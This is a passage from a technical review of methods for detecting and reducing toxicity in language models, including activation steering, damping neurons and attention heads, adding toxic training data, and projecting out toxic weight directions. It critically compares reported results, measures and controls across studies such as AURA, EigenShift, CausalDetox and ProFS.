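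The size of the toxicity effect is also less certain than it appears in the table. Turner and colleagues compared their result for OPT with published scores from Pei, Yang and Klein (2023), whose method, *PREADD*, lowers toxicity by contrasting the model's predictions with and without a prefix that encourages toxic text. OPT's toxicity score was 0.112 with activation addition and 0.122 with the better version of PREADD. But unsteered OPT scored 0.134 in Turner and colleagues' test and 0.152 in Pei and colleagues', a gap (0.018) almost as large as the effect of activation addition (0.022). Pei and colleagues sampled from all possible next words, whereas Turner and colleagues sampled only from the most likely ones and penalised repetition. Relative to its own baseline, PREADD lowered toxicity by 20%, slightly more than activation addition did.

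### A non-toxic vector made without toxic comments

The mean-centring experiment by Jorgensen and colleagues bears more directly on the question, because they scored sentiment and toxicity separately on the same outputs. Their vector is

v = mean(target texts) − mean(ordinary text)

The ordinary text was about 200 passages from a reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. One set of target texts was Jigsaw comments that scored exactly zero on every toxicity label. Another was 500 short "loving" paragraphs written by GPT-3.5.

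Unlike the usual difference of means d, the non-toxic vector is computed without any toxic comments. It captures how harmless online comments differ from web pages in general, and neither set should contain much abuse. Three of the five sample comments in the paper are thanks or praise, such as "Very impressive!", so the vector might work by making the text more positive.

Jorgensen and colleagues tested their steering method on GPT-2 Small. They cut 95 toxic comments in half and had the model continue each first half, either unsteered or steered with the non-toxic vector, the loving vector or the "Love" minus "Hate" vector. They also tried the loving average without subtracting the average for ordinary text. A classifier trained on sentences from film reviews scored sentiment, and the s-nlp RoBERTa classifier scored toxicity. They chose each vector's strength to minimise the toxicity score.

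The loving vector did best on both measures. The non-toxic vector lowered toxicity without raising sentiment much. If toxicity were just negative sentiment, that vector should have made the text clearly more positive. Jorgensen and colleagues present these results only as charts, so the effects are hard to compare with those of other studies.

The non-toxic vector and the s-nlp classifier both come from Jigsaw comments, which could have favoured that vector. But the loving vector uses no Jigsaw comments and scored better, so the shared data is less of a concern here.

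The choice of measure is a bigger problem. Jorgensen and colleagues averaged the logarithm of the probability that a text is toxic, and this average is very sensitive to changes in texts that were already harmless. Suppose a model writes ten continuations, one with a toxicity probability of 0.9 and nine with 0.01. Lowering the 0.9 to 0.1 removes most of the toxicity but reduces the average logarithm by only 0.22. The average falls by 2.07 if the other nine instead drop from 0.01 to 0.001, a change readers would hardly notice.

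Sample continuations in the paper's appendix suggest that this matters in practice. Only one of the five unsteered samples is abusive. One prompt is the start of a question asking a Wikipedia user why they are so evil. The unsteered model finishes the question and then describes a pleasant family life. With the non-toxic vector, the completed question is followed by fragments of dialogue about someone who had to die. Another steered sample is a run of capital letters that makes little sense.

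Much of the measured improvement could therefore come from changes to harmless text or from damage to the text. A sentiment classifier trained on film reviews may also fail to detect warmth in broken sentences. The result is weak evidence that toxicity and sentiment are separate.

### How topic and format enter a direction

How much of a topic goes into d depends on how unevenly the topic is spread between the two sets of comments. Suppose a share p of the toxic comments and a share q of the non-toxic ones are about politics, and let g be the difference in mean activation between political and other comments. If the effects of topic and toxicity simply add up, then

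d = (effect of toxicity) + (p − q)g

If p = 30% and q = 10%, the vector d contains 0.2g, so subtracting d would push the model away from politics as well as toxicity.

The same formula applies to format. Toxic and non-toxic comments from one website are all comments, so format cancels. It can't cancel in Jorgensen and colleagues' non-toxic vector, because one set is entirely comments and the other is mostly web articles. That makes p − q close to 1, so the vector includes almost the whole difference between a comment and an article.

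Their loving vector carried over vocabulary as well as affection. Several of GPT-3.5's loving paragraphs contain the phrase "forever grateful", and two of the steered samples repeat the word "forever", one of them three times in a row. The non-toxic vector's effect is harder to predict from the comments used to make it. Those comments are short and friendly, but the steered outputs drift towards story-like prose, often about an unnamed woman.

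In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of topic in a controlled experiment. They built vectors for ten concepts from a steering benchmark, using either a natural mix of topics or a set in which about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. To build each vector, they subtracted the average over all the concepts from that concept's mean activation. With the skewed examples, the cosine between the steering vector and the topic direction was 0.849.

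Xenos and colleagues scaled every vector to the same length before steering. A vector of length 1 with a cosine of 0.849 to the topic direction moves the activation 0.849 along that direction and only √(1 − 0.849²) ≈ 0.53 in all other directions combined. The steering score, which combines concept expression, fluency and instruction-following on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic component from the vector brought the score back up to 0.583, so the skewed examples still contained the concept.

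In that experiment, topic made steering look worse because the judge checked whether the concept appeared and whether the answer followed the instruction, but in a toxicity test it could make steering look better. If subtracting d shifts the output from politics towards cookery, the output will probably contain fewer insults, and a toxicity scorer doesn't penalise a change of subject.

Matching the two sets of comments can reduce this problem. *ConVAWG* (2026), which steers models towards toxic text to generate synthetic abusive dialogue, pairs toxic and clean comments from Civil Comments and filters the pairs by length and by similarity of meaning. This should remove much of the difference in topic and format, but probably not the difference in swearing, as with polite rewrites.

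Matching can't remove associations that the model has learned. One of the toxicity vectors that Lee and colleagues transferred between GPT-2 models promotes "Redditor" along with swear words, although the Jigsaw comments come from Wikipedia and Civil Comments. Turner and colleagues' vector for "Anger" minus "Calm" also led GPT-2-XL to write about being banned from Reddit, though neither word refers to Reddit. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, so it may associate anger and abuse with online arguments.

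### Steering towards anger

The experiments with love and non-toxic comments lower toxicity. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) instead steered towards a negative emotion. They trained probes on LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct's activations to tell angry Reddit comments from joyful ones, then added the probes' weight vectors at three layers while the model responded to the prompt "Write one sentence."

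Choi and Weber collected 40 sentences steered towards joy and 40 steered towards anger. They counted how many of the words appeared in an English dictionary, and how many of those were on a public list of obscenities. Three people also rated the sentences in random order, without knowing how the model had produced them.

| | Steered towards joy | Steered towards anger |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone (1 = very negative, 10 = very positive) | 7.29 | 1.08 |
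| Coherence (1 to 10) | 8.45 | 2.43 |
| Share of words in the dictionary | over 99% | about 50% |
| Swear words, as a share of dictionary words | 0% | about 42% |

Roughly a fifth of the words in the angry outputs were therefore swear words, even though the prompt had no emotional content. Steering along an emotion direction built without toxicity labels can evidently produce profanity. General damage from the steering is unlikely to explain this, because steering towards joy with the same strength left the text readable, and damage alone would not favour swear words so heavily.

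The angry outputs provide much less evidence about hostility. Choi and Weber did not ask the raters whether a sentence insulted or threatened anyone, which would often have been hard to tell with half the words unrecognisable. The ratings of emotional tone may largely reflect the swearing, since the raters had little else to judge. Perspective or Detoxify would probably have given many of these sentences a high score, but that would mostly have confirmed that they contained obscenities.

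The direction could have become associated with swearing in two ways. Angry Reddit comments probably contain more swear words than joyful ones, so the probe may have learned to detect swearing as part of anger, much as a toxicity probe does. The model itself may also associate anger with swearing, whatever comments the probe was trained on. Choi and Weber suggest that the direction represents the intensity of negative feeling, and that later training to make the model polite may have left it unable to write coherent angry text.

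Turner and colleagues' "Anger" minus "Calm" vector gave a clearer result. GPT-2-XL normally continued "I think you're" with a remark about advertising costs. With the vector added, it wrote an obscene insult and then attacked the reader's "shitty little community", so the output was hostile as well as profane. A random vector of the same size changed the output but left it about as coherent as before.

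That sample was selected as the most striking of three, though. In Llama-13B, the same vector led the model to call the reader "a very lucky person". Another version, built from activations near the start of GPT-2-XL, produced obscene insults in some samples and "you're a very nice person" in others. This version may have represented strong feeling but not whether it was good or bad.

### Anger is narrower than negative sentiment

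Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found little sign that sadness and fear promote swear words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. If toxicity were just negative sentiment, both should promote them. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write stories about characters feeling it, averaged the activations, and subtracted the average over all emotions. Every emotion had stories on the same 100 topics, so differences in topic should mostly have cancelled.

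They then projected the vectors onto the vocabulary and listed the five most promoted and five most suppressed tokens for twelve emotions. A common swear word is among the five most promoted for "angry" and the five most suppressed for "happy" and "calm". It isn't among the five most promoted for "sad", "afraid", "guilty", "nervous" or "desperate". The top tokens for "sad" relate to grief and tears. Claude's stories probably contained little swearing, so the link between anger and the swear word more likely comes from the model's training than from the stories.

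Five tokens per emotion is a small sample, but the pattern fits the emotion vectors that *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports for Llama and Qwen models. Each vector is the difference of means between comments expressing an emotion and neutral comments. The vectors varied mostly along valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant. Arousal, which runs from calm to agitated, was largely separate. Anger and sadness are both unpleasant, but anger has higher arousal.

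Sun and colleagues could also steer valence and arousal separately. Adding the arousal direction on neutral prompts raised the measured arousal of the text by 0.50 on a five-point scale, with almost no change in valence. But steering valence also raised arousal, by 0.49 towards pleasant and 0.22 towards unpleasant. A test meant to vary only sentiment can therefore change emotional intensity too. They did not score toxicity or count swear words. Doing so while steering towards sadness and then towards anger would show whether toxicity rises with negative sentiment in general or only with agitated emotions such as anger.

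Even if toxicity scores matched anger perfectly, that wouldn't show how they relate to hostility. People can be angry about an injustice without demeaning anyone, and they can express contempt calmly and politely. Sofroniew and colleagues' 171 emotion vectors include a separate one for "hostile", but they tested its effect on which activities the model preferred, not on abusive language. Comparing text steered with the "hostile" and "angry" vectors would be a useful start, if people rated contempt and threats separately from swearing.

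For an existing toxicity direction d, a researcher could build a sentiment direction from praise and complaint, scale it to length 1 as ŝ, and split d into two parts:

d = (d·ŝ)ŝ + r

The remainder r is perpendicular to the sentiment direction. If subtracting r lowers toxicity about as much as subtracting a vector of the same length along d, sentiment does not account for most of the reduction. If subtracting r has little effect and subtracting the sentiment part has most of the effect, the toxicity direction lowers toxicity mainly by making the text more positive. Swearing would need to be tested in the same way, because r could still contain all of the swearing component.

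## Whether the parts that detect toxic text also produce it

Steering along a toxicity direction changes a whole activation. Other methods edit only selected neurons or attention heads (the units that work in parallel within each attention step), usually those that best distinguish toxic from non-toxic text. This choice assumes that the parts of a model that respond to toxic text also help produce it. Neurons and heads chosen this way affect toxicity more than random ones, but how well they detect toxic text only loosely predicts how much they contribute to producing it.

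### AURA: damping the best detectors most

Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, introduced a method called AURA, which weakens neurons in proportion to their ability to detect toxicity. It uses 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences from the Jigsaw comments and treats each neuron as follows:

1. Run every sentence through the model and record the neuron's highest response to any token in it.
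2. Compute the neuron's AUROC, the probability that a random toxic sentence gets a higher response than a random non-toxic one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect detector has 1.
3. If the AUROC is above 0.5, multiply the neuron's response by α = 2(1 − AUROC) from then on. Otherwise leave the neuron alone.

In an invented example, a neuron's highest responses are 4 and 2 on two toxic sentences and 3, 1 and 0 on three non-toxic ones. The toxic sentence has the higher response in five of the six possible toxic and non-toxic pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6 ≈ 0.83 and α is 1/3. The neuron's response is then multiplied by α whatever the text is about, so a response of 6 becomes 2. In the models that Suau and colleagues tested, the best detectors had an α of about 0.2 to 0.3, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.9.

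The table compares AURA with a cruder edit that zeroes the neurons that best detect toxic text. Suau and colleagues gave the cruder edit an advantage by tuning the number of zeroed neurons for each model, whereas AURA has nothing to tune. The toxicity scores are for 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 continuations each, and the numbers in brackets are perplexity on Wikipedia.

| Model | Unedited | AURA | Best detectors set to zero |
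|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 (6.24) | 0.173 (6.96) | 0.103 (6.78) |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.379 (5.98) | 0.218 (7.96) | 0.131 (7.92) |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 (9.00) | 0.180 (9.52) | 0.346 (8.99) |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 (5.98) | 0.187 (6.32) | 0.290 (6.04) |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.382 (29.07) | 0.289 (28.11) | 0.348 (28.90) |

AURA's best result is on Mistral, where it reduced toxicity by a factor of 2.2 and raised perplexity by 0.72. Zeroing the same neurons reduced toxicity there by a factor of 3.7, with a smaller rise in perplexity. Zeroing also reduced toxicity more than AURA did in Llama-2, though it lowered accuracy on common-sense questions by 4 points. Matching the damping to each neuron's AUROC therefore worked better than zeroing in three of the five models.

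The strongest support for AURA's assumption comes from a control with random neurons. In MPT-7B, halving the responses of a well-chosen number of top detectors reduced toxicity by a factor of up to 2.3. Doing the same to random neurons raised perplexity and left toxicity almost unchanged. The top detectors must therefore play some role in producing toxic output.

The test is partly circular because the s-nlp classifier, which scores the output, was also trained on Jigsaw comments. Human annotators also found AURA's continuations about half as toxic as the original model's, so bias in the classifier can't explain the whole effect. But their ratings don't show how much of the improvement came from removing swear words. AURA did little to counter some instructions for a chat model to be unethical and foolish. Suau and colleagues attribute this to the Jigsaw sentences not covering those ideas.

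### Responding to toxicity and writing it

AURA scores a neuron only by what it responds to. The neuron's effect on the next word depends on what it writes into the residual stream, which AURA does not measure. Two neurons that respond to insults in the same way would therefore be damped equally, even if one promotes "sorry" and the other promotes more insults.

Damping detectors could also lower toxicity without weakening anything that produces it. Language models tend to continue in the tone of the text so far, so a model that registers less hostility in a prompt may answer it as if it were ordinary text. AURA's results suggest that this is at most part of the explanation. In Falcon-7B the score fell by 0.215 on toxic prompts and by 0.199 on non-toxic ones, where there was much less hostility to miss. (The model also reads its own earlier words, so it could still fail to register an insult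 that it had just written.)

Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Redefining Experts* that methods like AURA conflate neurons that detect toxicity with neurons that generate it. They say that suppressing both damages the model's language and its ability to recognise toxic text.

They first examined single neurons and concluded that these are unreliable detectors of toxicity. In Llama-3.1, 18.6% of neurons had an AUROC above 0.5 on Jigsaw comments, but only 7.1% were above 0.55. Sorting a whole layer's activations into two clusters gave an AUROC of about 0.63.

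This is a weak argument against AURA. A neuron with an AUROC of 0.52 gets an α of 0.96, so AURA barely changes it, and the neurons that AURA dampens most are far better detectors than Shaik and colleagues' clusters. Many weak detectors could still have a large effect together, as the small shifts did in Yang and colleagues' models.

Their alternative, EigenShift, edits only the matrix W that turns the last-layer activation into word scores. They factor it by singular value decomposition:

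W = UΣVᵀ

The columns v₁, v₂, … of V are perpendicular directions in activation space, and Σ contains a number for each that sets how strongly it affects the word scores. The researchers let the model generate text, used a classifier to find toxic tokens, and took the activation from which the model had predicted each token. They then ranked the directions by

Δᵢ = vᵢ · (mean activation before toxic tokens − mean activation before other tokens)

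and reduced the strengths of the highest-ranked ones.

The bracketed term is a difference of means, so EigenShift also selects directions by how well they separate toxic from non-toxic cases. Its important change is to measure that separation just before the model writes a toxic word, when almost no computation remains. This makes it more plausible that the directions help produce toxic text, but the selection is still based on correlation.

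In Llama-2, EigenShift lowered the share of toxic outputs from 11.13% to 4.71% and raised perplexity from 6.23 to 9.84. When Shaik and colleagues ran AURA on the same model, toxicity fell further, to 3.59%, but perplexity rose to 19.3. Suau and colleagues reported a perplexity of only 7.96 for AURA in Llama-2, so the two set-ups probably differ in some important way. On Mistral, the toxicity rate was 4.65% with EigenShift and 6.75% with AURA.

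The LLaMA-2 result required setting 1,024 of the 4,096 directions to zero, so the edit was not precise. The 58% reduction in toxicity is also probably an overestimate. Weakening five directions by 10% left perplexity the same to two decimal places, yet the toxicity rate was 9.28% instead of 11.13%. Such a small edit should have almost no effect, so much of that difference probably comes from sampling or something else that varied between the runs. Measured from 9.28%, the full edit cut toxicity by about 49%.

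EigenShift leaves detection intact only because it changes the final matrix, which has no effect on the activations computed as the model processes a text. A probe on those activations would therefore work exactly as well as before. The experiment shows that toxic output can be reduced without editing the detectors, but the detectors may still help generate toxic text, because the final activation depends on everything the earlier layers computed.

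### Editing MLPs and attention at the same depth

*Where Does Toxicity Live?* (Beniwal and Singh, 2026) compared MLPs with attention and found that the two may respond to toxicity about equally but have different effects when edited. If so, how strongly part of a model responds to toxicity doesn't always predict the effect of editing it.

For each layer, they measured how sensitive the model's confidence in its next word was to that layer's activations. They chose the layers where this sensitivity was higher for toxic sentences than for polite rewrites of them. For both attention and MLPs, these were early layers in TinyLlama and layers 19 to 23 in Llama-3.2-3B.

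They then edited the matrix W that produces each chosen component's output:

W → W − α δkᵀ / (k·k)

Here k is the mean input to the matrix on toxic text, and δ is the difference between the toxic and neutral means, converted where necessary to the size of the output. The edit subtracts αδ from the output when the input equals k and subtracts nothing when the input is perpendicular to k, which is why Beniwal and Singh say it spares neutral text. But neutral inputs are unlikely to be perpendicular to k, because k is an ordinary mean and includes whatever toxic and neutral text have in common. In practice the edit is probably close to subtracting αδ from every output.

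They scored the outputs with PolyGuard, a safety classifier that flags violence, sexual content and privacy violations as well as hate.

| Change in the share of outputs flagged by PolyGuard | TinyLlama | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| MLPs edited | −6.4 points | −5.6 points |
| Attention edited | +4.6 points | +3.6 points |

Beniwal and Singh suggest that MLPs store toxic associations more directly than attention does, and that disturbing attention makes the models refuse or evade more often, which PolyGuard may penalise. A second classifier, LlamaGuard, rated the attention edits as an improvement, so it is unclear whether those edits help or hurt.

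Chance could also easily explain the increases after editing attention. The flagged shares in the paper's main table are all multiples of 0.2%, which would fit 500 outputs per condition. With that many independent outputs, the difference between two shares has a standard error of about 3 points. The table also gives two different shares for the unedited Llama model, 37.8% and 39.8%. The evidence for the MLP edits is better, because a gentler edit to ten of TinyLlama's layers lowered its share from 44.6% to 29.8%. The study gives a reason to test attention and MLPs separately, but its results are too uncertain to establish that attention heads that respond to toxicity suppress it.

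### Selecting heads by an estimate of causal effect

In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to select which attention heads to steer by a causal criterion instead of by detection. They modified inference-time intervention, which steers the heads with the most accurate probes.

Their criterion is the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS). For a feature Z and a label Y, it is the probability that Y would equal y if Z were z and would not equal y otherwise:

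PNS = P(Y = y if Z = z, and Y ≠ y if Z ≠ z)

Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same text, so Wang and colleagues estimate a lower bound from labelled activations. They compress the outputs of the heads into a summary c of 32 numbers, meant to capture shared influences such as topic and style. Then they fit a linear model that predicts the toxicity label from a head's output z, with weights β, and from c, with weights γ. Writing z̃ and c̃ for the deviations of z and c from their averages, the head's score is

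(1/2σ²) Σ [(β·z̃)² + 2(β·z̃)(γ·c̃)]

summed over the texts, where σ² is the variance of the prediction error. A head scores highly if its output has a large effect on the predicted label after the model has allowed for c. The last term adds to the score when the head and the shared influences push the prediction the same way.

Despite its name, this still measures detection. Computing it involves no change to the language model, and Y labels text that the model reads rather than text it writes. Wang and colleagues do not claim to have fully identified causes inside the model, and they use interventions to check their choice of heads.

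The interventions steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on prompts from three datasets, and Detoxify scored the output. Averaged over the 12 combinations, the toxicity score was 0.293 without steering, 0.246 with the heads chosen by probe accuracy, and 0.220 with the heads chosen by PNS. The PNS heads gave lower scores in all 12 combinations, by 0.01 to 0.05. Heads chosen purely for detection therefore achieved about two thirds of the reduction that the PNS heads did.

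Two further tests on LLaMA-3-8B separate the effect of steering attention heads from the model's dependence on them. One test steered 36 heads with vectors computed from examples similar to each prompt. The other switched off 36 heads without steering.

| Heads edited | Toxicity when steered | Toxicity when switched off | Perplexity when switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.250 | 0.250 | 13.0 |
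| Random | 0.245 | – | – |
| Most accurate probes | 0.204 | 0.239 | 30.5 |
| Highest PNS | 0.173 | 0.209 | 16.1 |

The accurate heads achieved 59% of the PNS heads' reduction when steered but only 26% when switched off. Switching off 12 of them raised toxicity slightly, to 0.258. Accuracy thus seems a better guide to where steering will work than to which heads the model relies on. One likely reason is that a head with well-separated outputs provides a clear direction for steering, whether or not the model normally uses it to write toxic text. The results of switching heads off are only suggestive, though, because the unedited score has a reported uncertainty of ±0.034.

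The benefit to readers is less certain than the Detoxify scores suggest. Two of the paper's authors rated 60 outputs per condition without knowing which method had produced them. Their average toxicity rating was 0.240 for the unsteered model, 0.203 with steering on the accurate heads and 0.184 with steering on the PNS heads. The gap between the two methods is equivalent to about two of the 120 ratings in each condition. In the larger Vicuna-13B, steering never lowered the Detoxify score by more than about 4%.

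Two of the test datasets derive from collections that include implicit hate, which helps separate hostility from swearing. In one example, the unsteered model wrote that women should obey their husbands because it is their natural role. With steering, it called the idea outdated and recommended mutual respect. Neither version contains a swear word, so the change is in the attitude expressed. However, Wang and colleagues chose the example and do not report how often such changes occurred.

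### Adding toxic text to a model's training

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, examined whether a model is easier to steer if it learns to separate toxic text from other text more clearly.

They expected so because a model has to represent more features than its activations have dimensions, which means that the features' directions can't all be perpendicular. They define the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

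Eᵢ = max |vᵢ·vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

where each v is a direction of length 1. Steering along an entangled direction therefore affects other features too. In tiny models trained on artificial sequences, a rare feature became less entangled when it appeared more often in the training data.

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, from scratch. The training data for every version included the same filtered web text, with posts from the forum 4chan making up between 0% and 25% of the total. They then trained a probe on every attention head using texts that people had labelled as toxic or not. Average probe accuracy was about 1 percentage point higher with 25% 4chan data than with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18), and more heads had unusually high accuracy.

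They then steered 30 heads at three strengths and used Perspective to score the output from 0 to 100. The table compares the model trained without 4chan data to the one trained with 10%. Loss on ordinary web text measures damage to the model, and a rise of 0.1 in loss raises perplexity by about 11%.

| 4chan data | Steering | ToxiGen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
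| 0% | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 0% | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 0% | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model whose training data included 4chan was more toxic than the other model. With weak steering of the same strength, it was less toxic, and its loss was nearly the same. This advantage was large on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups, but depended on steering strength on RealToxicityPrompts. There, at a loss of roughly 2.85 to 2.88, the 4chan model scored 14.3 and the other 13.3, so the toxic training data no longer helped. Li and colleagues used ToxiGen texts for their probes, which may be why steering worked better on ToxiGen prompts.

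Toxic training data therefore improved both detection and steering, but only detection kept improving beyond 10% 4chan data. Past that point, toxicity after steering started to rise again, although it stayed below that of the steered model without 4chan data. A researcher who chose the training mix by detection alone would have used more 4chan data than was best for steering.

It's also unclear whether better separation caused the better steering. Instructing the model to be respectful lowered its score on RealToxicityPrompts from 46.1 to 24.8 with 10% 4chan data, but only from 31.2 to 31.0 without it. Preference tuning lowered the scores to 13.0 and 29.7, respectively. Neither method uses a toxicity direction, so the 4chan data seems to have made toxicity easier to control in general. All the added toxic text also came from 4chan, which has a recognisable style, and the model may have learned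 to associate toxicity with that style. If so, any method that moves the model away from that style would also reduce toxicity.

### How encoded toxicity relates to toxic output

*Aligned Probing* tests whether models that encode more information about toxicity also produce more toxic text. It covers more than 20 existing models, generating 25 continuations for each of 22,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scoring toxicity with Perspective. At every layer, linear probes predict the prompt's toxicity score from the model's activations. The correlation between the predicted and actual scores measures how strongly the model encodes the prompt's toxicity. The study compares this measure with the expected maximum toxicity of each model's output.

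Models that encoded the prompt's toxicity more strongly wrote less toxic text, and the study also reports causal evidence for this relationship. This suggests that detecting toxicity does not mainly serve to produce it. A model that detects an insult can use that information to continue in the same tone or to respond politely, and training may determine which it does. AURA removes the information in both cases, so a model that relies on it to stay polite could become more toxic.

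But the pattern between models doesn't always hold when a single model is changed. *Aligned Probing* also finds that preference tuning against toxicity makes the output less toxic while removing much of the model's information about toxicity. AURA similarly lowers toxicity by weakening detectors. Models from different developers differ in many ways besides how they encode toxicity, and any of these differences could contribute to the pattern.

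The study also compares each prompt's score with the score of its most toxic single word. For profanity and sexual content, the single word usually scores higher than the whole prompt, whereas threats and attacks on identity depend more on context. Models encode toxicity especially strongly when single words convey it. Neurons or heads selected with general toxicity labels may therefore mainly detect rude words, even if editing them also affects hostility.

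The studies disagree about which layers detect toxic text. *Aligned Probing* finds the most information about toxicity in lower layers, while Shaik and colleagues' best layers for detection were about 60 to 80% of the way through models that generate text. Beniwal and Singh's method picked early layers in one model and late layers in another. The studies used different measures on different models, but their results would lead a researcher to edit different layers.

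Detection still helps narrow the search, since editing random neurons or heads had almost no effect on toxicity. But it doesn't predict the size of an edit's effect well, and it may not always predict whether toxicity will fall or rise. A more direct test would switch off one head at a time and measure how closely the change in toxicity follows that head's accuracy as a detector. Repeating this with hostile prompts that contain no rude words would show whether the heads that affect swearing also affect contempt.

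## Removing toxic directions, and whether one is enough

Ablation tests whether a model needs a direction to produce toxic text. In GPT-2 Medium, removing two directions from the upper layers' MLP weights lowered the toxicity score by 44%. Both directions mainly promote crude words. For threats and attacks on identity, removing several directions lowers the score much more than removing one. Researchers disagree about whether a model has one set of toxic directions or a different set in each layer.

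### An early toxic subspace

Several perpendicular directions span a subspace, and removing it means setting an activation's component along each direction to zero. Wang, Sudhakar and Ji (2021), in *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace*, looked for a toxic subspace in BERT. They used a classifier to find the words that made a comment toxic and replaced them with BERT's placeholder for a hidden word. For example, they replaced "idiot" in "you're a complete idiot if that's what you think". They then took the difference between BERT's encodings of each comment's two versions, found the directions along which these differences varied most, and selected seven.

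The test of the subspace applied a classifier trained on unedited encodings to edited ones, using 1,000 toxic and 1,000 non-toxic texts from each dataset. On Civil Comments, the classifier labeled 834 toxic and 300 non-toxic comments as toxic before the edit, and none after it.

This doesn't show that the information about toxicity was gone. Removing the subspace may have moved all the comments to the same side of a boundary fitted to the original encodings. Another result in the paper suggests this can happen. On the Wikipedia comments, removing just one candidate direction raised the number of texts classified as toxic from about 1,000 to 1,978, which must include nearly all the non-toxic ones. Training a new classifier on the edited encodings would show whether toxic and non-toxic comments could still be separated.

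Wang and colleagues left out text generation because they could not have separated the effect of removing the subspace from that of the generation step. Their result therefore applies only to detection. The subspace may also partly represent the placeholder, which appears in one version of every pair.

### How ProFS edits the weights

Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, removed toxic directions from models that write text. Their method, ProFS (projection filter for subspaces), needs pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts. They used 500 of the pairs that Lee and colleagues had generated with GPT-2 and PPLM. At each layer to be edited, ProFS works as follows:

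1. Subtract the activation for the non-toxic text from the activation for the toxic text in each pair, and stack the differences as the rows of a matrix T₀.
2. Average the non-toxic activations to get μ, and remove each row's component along μ: T = T₀(I − μμᵀ/‖μ‖²), where I is the identity matrix.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition T = UΣVᵀ and keep the first k columns of V, the directions v₁, …, v_k that account for most of the differences.
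4. Remove these directions from the matrix W, whose columns are the layer's value vectors:

W → (I − P)W, with P = v₁v₁ᵀ + … + v_kv_kᵀ

The last step applies the usual ablation formula to each value vector. After this, the edited MLPs can no longer write along the removed directions, but attention and the unedited lower layers still can.

Removing μ is necessary because the subtraction in the first step doesn't cancel everything unrelated to toxicity. Uppaal and colleagues model the two activations in a pair as

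x⁺ = a⁺μ + toxic part + context + noise

x⁻ = a⁻μ + context + noise

Subtracting cancels the context if both texts share it, but leaves (a⁺ − a⁻)μ. In GPT-2, μ promotes commas and words such as "the" and "and", so this remainder reflects the difference in how strongly the two texts draw on very common words.

An invented example with three coordinates (common words, toxicity and topic) shows what can go wrong. Suppose there are two pairs:

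| | Toxic text | Non-toxic text | Difference | After removing μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (14, 3, 2) | (10, 0, 2) | (4, 3, 0) | (0, 3, 0) |
| Pair 2 | (6, 3, −2) | (10, 0, −2) | (−4, 3, 0) | (0, 3, 0) |

The average non-toxic activation μ is (10, 0, 0). Before removing μ, the squared differences add up to 32 for common words and 18 for toxicity, so the top singular vector is the common-word direction. After removing μ, it is the toxicity direction. Projecting that direction out turns a value vector (5, 2, 1) into (5, 0, 1). Without removing μ, the edit would produce (0, 2, 1), which removes the neuron's contribution to common words and leaves its toxicity intact. Using k = 2, still without removing μ, would produce (0, 0, 1), which removes both.

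A difference of means would not have this problem here, because the 4 and −4 cancel in the average. Singular value decomposition depends on the squared differences, so it picks up anything that differs strongly between the members of a pair, even if those differences average to zero.

Uppaal and colleagues tested GPT-2 with and without this step. Skipping it lowered the toxicity score from 26.8% to 9.9% but raised perplexity from 32.5 to 94.9, so the broken model would look better if judged by toxicity score alone. That model continued "Bloody Sunday" with a repeated fragment of code, and another of its three sample outputs still contained an obscenity.

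### Results in five models

The edit removed two directions from GPT-2 Medium and ten from each of the larger models. The models continued the 1,199 difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and Detoxify scored the continuations. The table gives toxicity scores in percent, with perplexity on Wikipedia text in brackets. Mistral-SFT is Mistral-7B further trained on example conversations.

| Model | Unedited | DPO | ProFS |
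|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 48.00 (29.70) | 36.36 (29.86) | 26.83 (32.50) |
| Mistral-7B | 42.45 (7.49) | 36.42 (7.52) | 30.40 (7.99) |
| Mistral-SFT | 33.45 (8.22) | 23.96 (8.38) | 26.03 (8.83) |
| OPT-6.7B | 46.47 (14.67) | 45.31 (14.37) | 43.49 (13.83) |
| GPT-J-6B | 45.31 (13.24) | 43.67 (13.96) | 37.36 (14.53) |

The effect ranges from a 44% reduction in GPT-2 to 6% in OPT. ProFS beat DPO in four of the five models, but DPO had only 2,000 training pairs in this comparison. With all 24,576 pairs, DPO lowered GPT-2's Detoxify score to 21% in Yang and colleagues' experiment. ProFS therefore needs less data, but it isn't necessarily more effective when data is plentiful.

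The effect depends heavily on which layers are edited. The GPT-2 result comes from editing layers 15 to 24. Editing layers 1 to 10 instead raised toxicity to 74.6%, and editing all 24 layers left it at 49.8%, about where it started. General damage from projecting out directions therefore doesn't always lower the score, so it is a less likely explanation for the drop when the upper layers are edited. Removing two random directions from layers 15 to 24 would be a better control.

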